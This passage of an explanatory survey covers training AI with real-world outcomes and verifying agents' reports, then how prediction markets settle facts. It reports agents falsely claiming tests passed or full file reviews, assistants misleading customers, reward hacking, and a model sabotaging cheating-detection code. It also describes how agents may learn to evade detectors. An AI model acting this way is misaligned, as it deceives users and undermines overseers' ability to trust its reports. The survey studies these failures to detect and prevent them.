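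Other pitfalls can inflate results even without a leak. A model that finds a prediction market's price in its search results can match human forecasters by copying them. Luck also matters more when questions are related. If 100 questions all depend on an election with two equally strong candidates, a forecaster who answers 50% each time has a Brier score of 0.25. One who answers as if a particular candidate were certain to win scores either 0 or 1. The second forecaster's expected score is twice as bad, but she has an even chance of topping the rankings. Similarly, a model trained on six months of an economic boom may learn that booms continue.

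If a model forecasts events that haven't happened yet, it can't have seen the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a model 500 questions at 8 p.m. each day, stores its forecasts, looks up the outcomes the following evening and trains the model on the Brier score. One question was whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April would be 84–85°F. Three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, generally became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days of training.

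The daily schedule limits what the models can learn. It excludes questions that take longer than a day to settle, and the system discarded an average of 36% of the questions because it couldn't find an outcome at the set time. The models could look up prices on prediction markets, so some of the improvement may come from learning to find and copy those prices.

### Rating advice after its consequences

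All of these experiments reward a probability. A shopping assistant needs a different kind of reward, because its advice influences what the customer does. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate each answer right after they receive it. If an assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, a customer who wants 8K may give the answer the highest rating and find out the truth only after buying the television.

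*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) moved the rating later. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. A second model, the world model, then simulates what happens next, such as whether the television meets the customer's need. The customer rates the service only after this, so the rating depends on the effects of the assistant's answers rather than on the expectations they created. Consequence invariance rules out this kind of training signal for Bengio's Predictor.

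The main experiment used an invented shop. The assistant could see the price of each of three products and a table of eight features, but the customer had to ask about the features. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and simulated the consequences. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations for training. They measured the customer's benefit separately from the rating. Buying nothing counted as 0, and buying a product without the required feature counted as −1. For a suitable product, the benefit was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,250 when the cheapest suitable product was $1,000 scored 0.8.

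With immediate ratings, Llama 2 7B learned to please and mislead customers. The average rating rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average benefit fell to −0.71. When ratings came after the simulated purchase, the average rating was only 0.41, but the average benefit was +0.18. When the small Llama model simulated the consequences itself, less accurately, the benefit was still +0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the world model isn't given the sales conversation, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting that conversation. But a faulty simulation can still do harm. If it wrongly predicts that a cheap laptop will last for years, training will favour recommending that laptop.

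Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B with 200 people. Each person received a product requirement, questioned one of the two versions, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to keep the product.

| Result with human customers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after consequences |
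|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Ordinary feedback fails here because customers liked the two assistants about equally when a developer would normally collect the rating, as the first row shows.

The second assistant gave more truthful advice and its customers made better decisions, which is evidence of better conduct. Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks, although the training covered only shopping. On tests for invented facts, average accuracy was 44% for the original model, 43% after training on immediate ratings and 50% after training on later ones. In a privacy test, the three versions disclosed private email addresses in 13%, 16% and 9% of cases, respectively.

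The experiment is still narrow. The 200 people saw only ten different shopping scenarios, read answers the assistants had written in advance and spent no money of their own. Both models are old and small by current standards. The consequences were also easy to simulate, because a table of features determines whether a television has 8K resolution. A student can't look up in a table whether a course will lead to a good job. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences that develop over several stages would need a more flexible simulation.

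### Rewarding what an agent does

The firm can use one outcome to score four attempts at the same forecast, but if an agent proposes four different orders, the firm sees only the result of the one it places. The firm could simulate the missing results, as Liang and colleagues did, or place many similar orders and compare their average results.

Unlike the other forecasting experiments, *FutureWorld* requires the model to search the web before it answers, and training treats each search query as an action. If a query leads to a good forecast, the model becomes more likely to use it the next day. But the reward still depends only on the forecast, and the searches don't affect the events being forecast, such as the weather in Dallas. The experiment therefore shows that real outcomes can be used to train a model to gather evidence, but it provides little information about training agents whose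 actions affect the world, such as spending money or sending emails.

The other forecasting results have the same limit. Turtel and colleagues and Han and colleagues measured accuracy, calibration and, in one case, the profit from simulated bets. None of these measures would show whether training had made a model more honest about its own actions or more careful with other people's money. Of the experiments described here, only the one by Liang and colleagues shows better behaviour, and its training used simulated rather than real consequences.

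Real consequences would also give an agent more opportunities to interfere with its reward. In the shopping experiment, the assistant's part ended before the customer learned the outcome. A real assistant might still be in contact then and could try to persuade the customer that 8K resolution doesn't matter. A reward based on real outcomes therefore needs records that the agent can't alter and, where people give the ratings, a way to keep the agent from influencing the raters afterward.

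## Experiments on past facts: checking statements and agents' own reports

Statements about the past can usually be checked without waiting for an outcome, because the evidence already exists. For example, the web may show when a factory opened, and a log may show whether a programming agent ran the tests it reported running. Researchers have trained models with rewards for true statements about the world, but they have mostly measured how often agents' statements about their own work are false.

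### From an answer to a reward

A long answer can mix true and false statements, so a program has to separate them before it can check them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe how they did this at Meta. Their reward builds on VeriScore, an automatic fact-checker that works as follows:

1. A language model reads the answer and lists the separate claims in it.
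2. A program searches Google for evidence about each claim.
3. A language model compares each claim with the search results and decides whether they support it.
4. The program counts the supported claims, *F*, and all the claims, *T*. The Meta reward then uses *F*/(*T* + 1).

Adding 1 prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims. It also discourages very short answers. An answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.82, while an answer with one claim, also supported, scores 0.50. If the reward were the share of claims that were supported, the scores would be 0.90 and 1.00, and training would favour the one-claim answer.

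These checks are slow when run one step at a time. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that VeriScore, run this way, took 235 seconds and 33 searches per answer. At that speed, checking four answers to each of the 4,000 questions in the Meta experiment would take more than 1,000 hours. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran the steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds per answer.

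They trained Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The table gives the averages for different rewards. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward during training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
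| Supported share | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Supported share and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Supported share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The reward for support and detail produced the most accurate and detailed answers, but also the least helpful ones, because the model had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, the model answered that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term fixed this by increasing the reward whenever a language model judged the answer better than the original model's, so the reward again depends partly on an opinion.

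Before the training by reward, the model learned to imitate its own best-supported answers. That stage alone raised the supported share to 56%, but cut the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. Nobody checked the verdicts by hand, because doing so costs about $4 per answer. VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final measurement, although with different language models, so the trained model may have learned some of VeriScore's quirks.

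### One false claim among many

A single false claim barely lowers a reward based on the share of claims that are supported. An answer with 49 supported claims and one false claim scores 49/51, or 0.96, and removing the false claim raises the score only to 0.98. This would be a poor way to judge an agent's report in which 49 claims are trivial and the false one is "all tests passed".

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter reward. A language model compares the whole answer with passages from web pages, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes this all-or-nothing reward and the claim-by-claim one as the two representative ways to train models to write long, factual answers.

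The strict reward also favours short answers. If each claim is independently 98% likely to be right, an answer with ten claims has an 82% chance of earning the reward, and one with 30 claims has a 55% chance. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always earns a reward of 1. To keep the model from giving that answer to every question, training also penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training early if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

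With these precautions, the share of false claims in long answers fell by 39% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, while the number of correct claims stayed almost the same. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the share fell by 43%, compared with 29% under a claim-by-claim reward. On a test of general answer quality, the larger model's score fell by 1.4% under the strict reward and by 22.8% under the claim-by-claim reward.

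In short answers, the model learned to admit ignorance, which reduced wrong answers by 44% on one set of questions and 22% on another. When the researchers told it to guess, it was about as accurate as before, so it had kept most of its knowledge.

The strict reward can miss false claims when evidence is scarce. For example, a false claim about an obscure supplier earns the full reward if no web page contradicts it. The resolver that missed names on a US sanctions list made a similar mistake.

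### Setting a price on "I don't know"

It is easier to see how the reward affects guessing when questions have short, known answers, because the answers don't have to be split into claims. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for admitting that it didn't know. A model with a chance *p* of being right gets an average reward of 2*p* − 1 for answering, which is better than admitting it doesn't know only if *p* is above 50%.

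Changing the reward for "I don't know" moves this threshold. Wei and colleagues tried four reward values with Llama 3.1 8B, which could read retrieved documents before answering questions from the CRAG question set.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays if *p* is above | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
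| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Between the first row and the third, wrong answers fell by half and correct answers by less than four percentage points. Between the third row and the last, correct answers fell by six more points and wrong answers by less than four. That second trade-off might suit a hospital but not a quiz website, so choosing the reward means deciding how much harm a wrong answer does.

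Wei and colleagues trained the model only on CRAG, with a reward of 0 for "I don't know", and then tested it on other questions.

| Test | Wrong before training | Wrong after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 43.5% | 19.4% | 48.8% | 56.6% |
| NaturalQuestions | 50.7% | 24.9% | 44.9% | 53.7% |
| HotpotQA | 49.0% | 14.9% | 44.6% | 52.3% |
| MuSiQue | 73.0% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
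| GSM8K (mathematics) | 16.3% | 12.7% | 83.0% | 84.6% |

The habit of admitting ignorance therefore carried over to new questions, and slightly to mathematics. It could also make a model decline too often. A Qwen model answering without retrieved documents cut its wrong answers from 61% to 13% on average, but its correct answers also fell, from 23% to 19%, and it declined to answer more than two thirds of the questions.

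However, improvement in one field doesn't always spread to others. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that 45% of the claims in DeepSeek-R1's long answers were supported, compared with 55% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same training in reasoning. They suspect that this training, which depends on reliable checks in mathematics and programming, neglects facts about the world. Both models are now old. No model in these experiments was asked what it had done, so they don't show whether rewarding true answers makes an agent's reports more honest.

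### Comparing a report with the log

Suppose an agent that maintains the manufacturer's ordering software reports that "all tests passed". To confirm this, the checker must find out whether the tests ran after the agent's last change to the code, whether they covered the part it changed, and whether the agent deleted or weakened any of them. A log that contains the words "200 tests passed" is not enough.

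*AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building and improving other agents, and compared their final reports with records of their actions. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. Six of the nine were about newly built agents. In four of those six, the coding agent said that the code worked or that it had verified the code, although the code had never run in its final form. In another, an agent called its work complete and said all the citations were valid, one round after a judge had told it that no citations matched.

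The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The sample is small, and if 13% of such reports were wrong, a sample this size would still contain no errors one time in twenty. But the result suggests that checkers should spend most of their time on claims of success.

Sometimes an agent checks something other than what the user cares about. In a case from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to verify that a feature was complete and working. The agent said it had reviewed the documents and code and run checks, and that all ten tasks were done. The developer then tried to add an internet address and got an error, because the database lacked a column the feature needed. An auditor who looked only for evidence that the agent had run checks could have accepted the report.

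The log must also be trustworthy. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a system in which agents can only propose changes. A central program accepts or rejects each proposal according to fixed rules and records every decision in a ledger that nobody can edit. In one example, two agents share a budget of $100,000. One proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and neither can see the other's plan. The central program receives both proposals and rejects the one that would exceed the budget.

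Sterling proves that the system always follows its rules and records each decision faithfully. The proof doesn't cover badly written rules or signals from outside the system. A ledger entry of "supplier confirmed delivery" proves that the central program received such a message, but the warehouse may still be empty.

### How often agents misreport their work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not establish it, so some of these claims may have been true by luck.

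They also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent, for example, set out to fix a database with missing tables. It added code to create them and said that this ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server, saw the same errors and complained. The agent then found that its code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. Sorting out such a claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 13 minutes of the agent's time.

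*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* used a simpler task, in which a program could measure what the agent had done. Researchers asked 12 models to review sets of files and describe the scope of their review. The program counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this generous standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those runs, the final report was misleading because the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

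The table shows the results for five of the models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |

Grok 4.6 left more files unopened than the other four and usually failed to mention it, so its users had the least reliable picture of the work. Yet a check for false statements alone would rank it as the most truthful of the five. Checking an agent's statements is therefore not enough unless the agent is also required to report certain things.

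The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. The instructions did not pressure the agents to lie, and the files fit within the amount of text each model could process. The misreporting rates still can't be used to predict how often agents misreport other work, because skipping a file in a long review is an easy shortcut.

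### Automatic detectors and a logic solver

Reading logs by hand doesn't scale, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to find unfaithful claims in agents' reports. It gives GPT-6 Astra a report, the records that precede it, and guidance based on the common types of false claim. The researchers compared its verdicts with human ones on 419 reports. With this guidance, the model scored 93% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, about 13 percentage points more than when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

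Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, let a language model answer only small questions and leave the final verdict to logic. Their system handled one case as follows:

1. An agent had to read a file about media ethics and summarise its three most contentious dilemmas. The tool for reading the file failed with an error message, but the agent wrote a detailed memo anyway and didn't mention the failure.
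2. A language model answered simple questions about the record. Did a tool fail? Yes. Did the agent give a substantive answer? Yes. Did it tell the user about any problem? No.
3. The system wrote these answers as facts in Dafny, a programming language with mathematical checks built in. It added the rule that a tool failure, a substantive answer and no disclosure together amount to deception.
4. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, worked out the verdict: deceptive.

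A language model that judged the whole record at once called the agent honest, apparently because the memo was well written. The full system asks 15 questions and combines the answers using five rules.

The next table gives average accuracy over seven agent models. Claude Opus 4.5 did the language work for all three methods.

| Test | Model judges the whole record | Model writes its own checking program | FormalJudge |
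|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe actions) | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| VitaBench (users' requirements) | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Deceivers (invented results) | 65% | 75% | 94% |

In further tests on invented results, a judge with only 7 billion parameters was over 90% accurate on agents ten times its size.

On the first two tests, the "correct" verdicts came from language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, so accuracy partly measures agreement between models. On the third, the researchers broke the agents' tools and expected a verdict of deception if the agent gave a substantive answer without disclosing the failure. The rule in the example above combines almost the same facts, so a high score was likely whenever the language model answered the small questions correctly. That score doesn't show that the system would catch a deception that no rule described.

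The language model still does the hardest part, which is breaking the user's wishes into facts to check and reading most of those facts from the record. An ordinary program can extract prices and dates. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the model's two steps. If the model wrongly answers that the agent disclosed the failure, Z3 will reach a false verdict even though its deduction is valid. If the model has a 97% chance of answering each of three questions correctly, and its errors are independent, it has about a 91% chance of answering all three correctly.

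In a case like the ethics memo, the solver adds little, because any program can work out whether two statements are true and a third is false. The small questions probably explain most of the gain there. A solver is more useful when many conditions interact, as in a travel booking where the hotel stay must begin on the day the flight arrives.

### Rewarding confessions

When a detector checks an agent's work, the agent has a reason to hide its mistakes. In late 2025, OpenAI described a way to remove that reason. After the model answers, it writes a separate confession about whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model confesses affects the reward for its answer.

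Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 by cheating on a faulty test. If admitting this cancelled the reward, the agent would lose 1 by reporting honestly. With separate rewards for the task and the report, the agent keeps the 1 and earns something extra for admitting that it cheated. This doesn't discourage cheating, but supervisors learn from the report that the test is faulty and can repair it.

Someone still has to decide during training which confessions are honest. A log can show whether the agent edited a test file, but not whether it meant to cheat or misunderstood the task, so a reward for explaining motives would again depend on a judge's opinion.

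### When the check becomes the target

The assistant that listed facts about immigration law is an example of reward hacking because its answer passed the fact-checker but told the user little about Leon Wildes. Yang and colleagues cite another case, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict how a computer system would respond to an agent. It began to add assurances of success to its predictions, and a model judge scored these predictions higher although they were no more accurate.

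Learning to cheat on one kind of task can lead a model to misbehave on others. In a study from late 2025, Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests and then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to programming rewards, for example by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code for detecting cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misconduct did not appear. What the model learned seems to have depended on whether it associated cheating with breaking the rules.

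Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a system can do. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon". This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR reported a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure robust. In August 2026 it reported that OpenAI's agents had shown a strong interest in how a test's scorer worked.

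Rewards for honest reports could fail in the same way. If an agent loses a point for each false claim, it can avoid all penalties by writing something vague, such as "I have worked on the tests". Admitting failure earns no more than this, so the agent has no reason to admit it. A firm could require answers to fixed questions, such as how many tests ran after the last change and how many failed, and treat a missing answer as a false one. As before, the agent must not be able to alter the records used to check its answers.

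Training against a detector also makes the detector's past accuracy less informative. FaithDetector's 93% was measured on agents that had never been rewarded for getting past it. A firm that used FaithDetector as a reward would need a second check that plays no part in training, such as a person who checks a random sample of reports against the logs. If the detector then flags fewer false claims each month while the person finds as many as before, the agent has learned to get past the detector.

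## Deployed systems: how prediction markets settle facts

Anyone whose reward depends on a verdict has a reason to corrupt it. Prediction markets have faced this problem for years, with traders' money at stake instead of a training reward. On Polymarket, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so someone has to establish what happened. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that traders wagered $54.4 billion on the 435,672 Polymarket markets that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. Kalshi, Polymarket's regulated rival, rules on disputes itself, while Polymarket leaves most of them to UMA, whose judges are anonymous holders of a digital token.

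### How the optimistic oracle works

UMA calls its system an "optimistic oracle" because it accepts an answer unless someone objects. Polymarket and UMA describe the process in their documentation:

1. Polymarket publishes the rules for a market, including the source that will settle it and the end date.
2. Once the outcome seems clear, anyone may propose an answer by posting a bond, usually $750.
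3. For two hours, anyone may dispute the answer by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer recovers the bond and earns a small reward.
4. After a first dispute, someone makes a new proposal. If someone disputes that one too, the question goes to the token holders.
5. People submit evidence for a day or two. Holders who have staked their tokens, meaning locked them up, then have 24 hours to cast secret votes and another 24 hours to reveal them. Each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake.
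6. An answer wins if it gets at least 65% of the stake. Otherwise the vote goes to another round.
7. UMA takes some tokens from those who voted against the majority or did not vote, and gives them to the majority. The losing side of the dispute also forfeits its bond.

A market with no dispute settles in about two hours, and one that goes to a vote takes four to six days.

Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* gives the proposer's reward as $2. If someone disputes every wrong answer, risking a $750 bond to earn $2 makes sense only for a proposer who is more than 99.7% sure. The bond is a weaker deterrent for a trader who will gain $10,000 if a false answer stands. That trader profits on average from proposing the false answer unless the chance of a successful dispute is above 93%. Traders on the other side would lose money, so they have a strong reason to watch for false proposals, but they have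 only two hours to notice one. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* makes this point after a market on the Dodgers baseball team settled wrongly.

The lack of a dispute is therefore weak evidence that an answer is accurate. The survey cited earlier reported that UMA's human answers were 98.2% accurate. However, a blog post by UMA (2025) describes the same figure as the share of proposals that nobody disputed, which would include any false answers that everyone overlooked.

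### Why voters might tell the truth

The voting system has no independent record of the right answer, so it treats the majority's answer as correct. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* justifies this with the idea of a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. If strangers are asked who won a football match, and they all want to give the same answer but cannot make a deal beforehand, the easiest answer to agree on is the true one.

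According to UMA, the penalty for a wrong or missed vote is 0.1% of the voter's stake, so a voter with $100,000 in staked tokens would lose $100. She does best to vote the way she expects everyone else to vote. Honest voting is therefore an equilibrium, but so is everyone voting for the same false answer. Stocktwits' *How UMA Turns Game Theory Into Data Integrity*, a promotional article, wrongly calls honesty the only dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever others do. An honest voter loses tokens whenever the majority votes dishonestly.

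Secret ballots make it harder for voters to copy each other or to prove that they kept a corrupt bargain. However, voters discuss disputes on public channels before voting and can learn how the largest holders usually vote.

The profit from a bet on the outcome can also outweigh the penalty. Suppose the same voter would gain $20,000 from a false verdict. Lying pays if her vote has more than about a 0.5% chance of changing the result, because 0.5% of $20,000 is the $100 she risks. A small holder will rarely have that much influence, but a large one often will.

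### What it costs to buy a verdict

Nethermind's *UMA Protocol* gives the system's original security rule, which is that buying 51% of the tokens must cost more than anyone could gain by corrupting the vote. UMA later raised the threshold for a verdict to 65%. It also makes voters wait a week to withdraw their tokens, and argues that the token price would fall sharply in that week if a false verdict destroyed trust in the system.

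The following comparison uses invented figures. Voters have staked 20 million tokens worth $1 each, so an attacker needs the votes of 13 million tokens. The table leaves out trading costs and any rise in price while the attacker buys.

| Method of getting 65% of the votes | Cost if the price then halves | Cost if the price holds |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 13 million staked tokens and sell them later | $6.5 million | $0 |
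| Already own 5 million and persuade the owners of 8 million more | $2.5 million | $0 |
| Bribe the owners of 13 million tokens to cover the 0.1% penalty | $13,000 | $13,000 |

An attacker who stands to gain $3 million from a false verdict would lose money with the first method if the token's price halved, but would profit from the second. Bribery looks very cheap because a small owner can ignore the effect of one vote on the price. A large owner would demand compensation for the expected fall, which is a reason to have some large holders.

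The main weakness of UMA's argument, shown in the last column, is that the token's price will fall only if people recognise the verdict as corrupt. When a question is ambiguously worded, a false verdict looks like one side of a reasonable disagreement, and the attacker may lose nothing. The same tokens can also decide several markets in one week, so corruption has to cost more than the attacker could gain from all of them combined. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* reports that UMA votes settled roughly $1 billion in Polymarket contracts in April 2026 alone. One attacker could win only part of that sum, but nothing ensures that the tokens' value rises with the amount bet.

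### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, traders could bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump before April. cryptonewz (2025) reports that the price of "yes" rose from an implied 9% chance on 24 March to 100% by the next day, although the two governments had announced no agreement. The market had about $7 million in trades. After a dispute, UMA's voters decided on "yes", and traders who had bet on "no" lost their money.

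Polymarket admitted that the market had settled too soon, but said this was not a "market failure" that would justify refunds. It promised clearer rules.

People disagree about why the vote went wrong. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* blames one large holder who cast many "yes" votes. Gensyn says that this holder controlled more than 25% of UMA's tokens and forced the result. If the holder cast only about 25% of the votes, others must have voted "yes" too, because even a simple majority requires more than 50%.

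Boorghani's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* reports a different explanation from a Polymarket user called Tenadome. According to Tenadome, the voters were the large holders who take part in every dispute and do not trade on Polymarket, and they ignored a clarification of the rules because they wanted their rewards and feared the penalty for voting against the majority. If this is right, the voters could have reached the false verdict without an attacker, as long as each expected the others to choose "yes".

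In June 2025, UMA nevertheless wrote that its voters "always converge on the truth" when a prediction market goes to a vote.

### Who holds the votes

*The Wall Street Journal* investigated UMA's voters in May 2026. In *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (2026), Osipovich and Kessler report that more than 1,150 Polymarket bets had already led to disputes that year and that nothing stops token holders from voting on their own bets. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, summarises the newspaper's other findings:

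- In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.
- At least 60% of active voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts.
- In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome.

Gensyn also credits the *Journal* with finding that nine wallets control nearly half of the votes, but that figure seems to come from Bloomberg. Cross's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* quotes Bloomberg's analysis, which found that nine wallets accounted for roughly half of all tokens voted on Polymarket markets over three years. These wallets had "essentially always voted together and for the winning position."

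That record is weak evidence of good judgement, because wallets that together cast half of the votes largely decide which position wins. The *Journal*'s figures do not prove corruption. A voter linked to a Polymarket account may not have had money on the disputed market, and a voter with a stake may not have changed the result. But the count could also be too low, because an anonymous voter can bet from an account that nobody can trace.

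Some voters defend the conflict of interest. UMA.rocks, a group that pools its members' votes, expelled a prominent member known as "Scout" over allegations of market manipulation. He admitted that he regularly voted on markets in which he held positions, and told the *Journal* that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". People with money at stake often do know the rules and the evidence best, but they could supply that knowledge as witnesses while someone else gives the verdict.

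### Disputes over wording

Even honest judges would have struggled to settle a 2026 market on whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any of its bitcoin by 31 May. On 1 June, the company reported to the US securities regulator that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. The price of "yes" rose to 81%. Polymarket then clarified that confirmation after the deadline did not count, and the price collapsed.

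Under the written rule, the market would settle as "yes" if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by the deadline. The rule did not require anyone to confirm the sale by then. Polymarket's documentation says that clarifications cannot change the fundamental intent of a question. One trader said he had lost $500,000. When Cross wrote about the case, traders had disputed two proposals to settle the market as "no", and "yes" was trading below 1%.

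Other disputes are about the meaning of a single word. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026 traders disagreed about whether an interim agreement with Iran met a requirement for "permanent" peace. *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (Bloomberg, 2025) describes a bet on whether Polymarket would launch its US platform that year. The company opened the platform to a small group of testers, and nobody had specified whether that counted as a launch. Fortune reported in February 2026 that Kalshi had judged Cardi B's appearance at the Super Bowl ambiguous, while Polymarket had paid out on it. Both exchanges had the same footage, so more evidence about the show would not have resolved the disagreement.

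### Interfering with the source

A trader can avoid the judges by changing what the source reports. Polymarket offers five-minute contracts on whether the price of bitcoin will rise or fall. These used to settle on the price at a single moment, which Chainlink's data feed supplied automatically. Researchers from Stanford University and Singapore Management University examined about 16,000 of these contracts over two months. They repeatedly found bursts of buying or selling on the exchange Binance in the last seconds before settlement, according to CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026). They estimated that this trading had moved about $1.28 million from ordinary participants to more sophisticated traders.

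The feed could be entirely accurate in such a case, because the trades changed the real price. According to Assodigitale's *Polymarket introduce prezzi mediati per i mercati crypto a breve termine*, an almost certain bet lost in about a third of the periods the researchers classified as probably manipulated. The study did not prove intent and could not show that the same people traded on Binance and won the bets.

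In August 2026, Polymarket began settling these contracts on an average price, taken over 30 seconds for the five-minute contracts. Pushing the price up by $30 for one second now raises that average by only $1. An attacker has to hold the price up longer, which costs more and gives other traders time to bring it back down.

Physical instruments are also vulnerable. Gensyn describes a market on the temperature in Paris in April 2026 that depended on one airport sensor. The sensor's readings contradicted every other weather source, and one trader won over $21,000. Authorities were investigating whether someone had heated the sensor, perhaps with a hairdryer. Comparing its readings with the other sources would have exposed the problem before the market paid out.

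### AI proposers and a higher voting threshold

UMA has also tested AI as a proposer. Its first attempt was right about 60% of the time, according to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025). In June 2025, UMA introduced the Optimistic Truth Bot. One part of the bot sends each question to either a web search tool or a tool that writes code to fetch sports results and prices. A second part, the "overseer", checks the answer and can order another attempt.

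UMA claims the following accuracy, after more than 3,000 markets:

| Type of market | Accuracy claimed by UMA |
|---|---|
| All markets | about 78% |
| Markets that settled as "yes" or "no" | 95% |
| Sports and asset prices | 99.3% |
| How often a speaker says a certain word | 72% |

The higher figures, 95% and 72%, leave out cases in which the right answer was that it was too early to tell. So they don't count the mistake a proposer most needs to avoid, since UMA says that premature proposals cause more than 80% of disputes. In June 2025, the bot was only posting recommendations on X, and people still made the actual proposals. UMA's stated aim was that "AI proposes and humans decide".

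Gensyn, a company that promotes AI for settling markets, wants to give the AI's answer more weight. Its developers would lock the model and its instructions before trading begins, so that nobody could adjust them to suit a bet. Token holders could overturn the model's answer only with a large majority. Gensyn calls an answer "credibly neutral" if it depends on the event and the evidence but not on who has bet what. UMA's bot may not meet this condition, because its overseer compares answers with market prices, which traders can move.

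Let *ε* be the chance that the report is wrong and *α* the share of votes needed to overturn it. An attacker needs a share *α* to overturn a correct report, but only a little more than 1 − *α* to stop honest voters from correcting a wrong one. Gensyn defines the system's vulnerability as the larger of (1 − *ε*)(1 − *α*) and *εα*, which is smallest when *α* = 1 − *ε*. For a report with a 5% chance of error, the figures are:

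| Share needed to overturn the report | Attacker's share to overturn a correct report | Attacker's share to protect a wrong report | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.48 |
| 65% | 65% | 35% | 0.33 |
| 95% | 95% | 5% | 0.05 |

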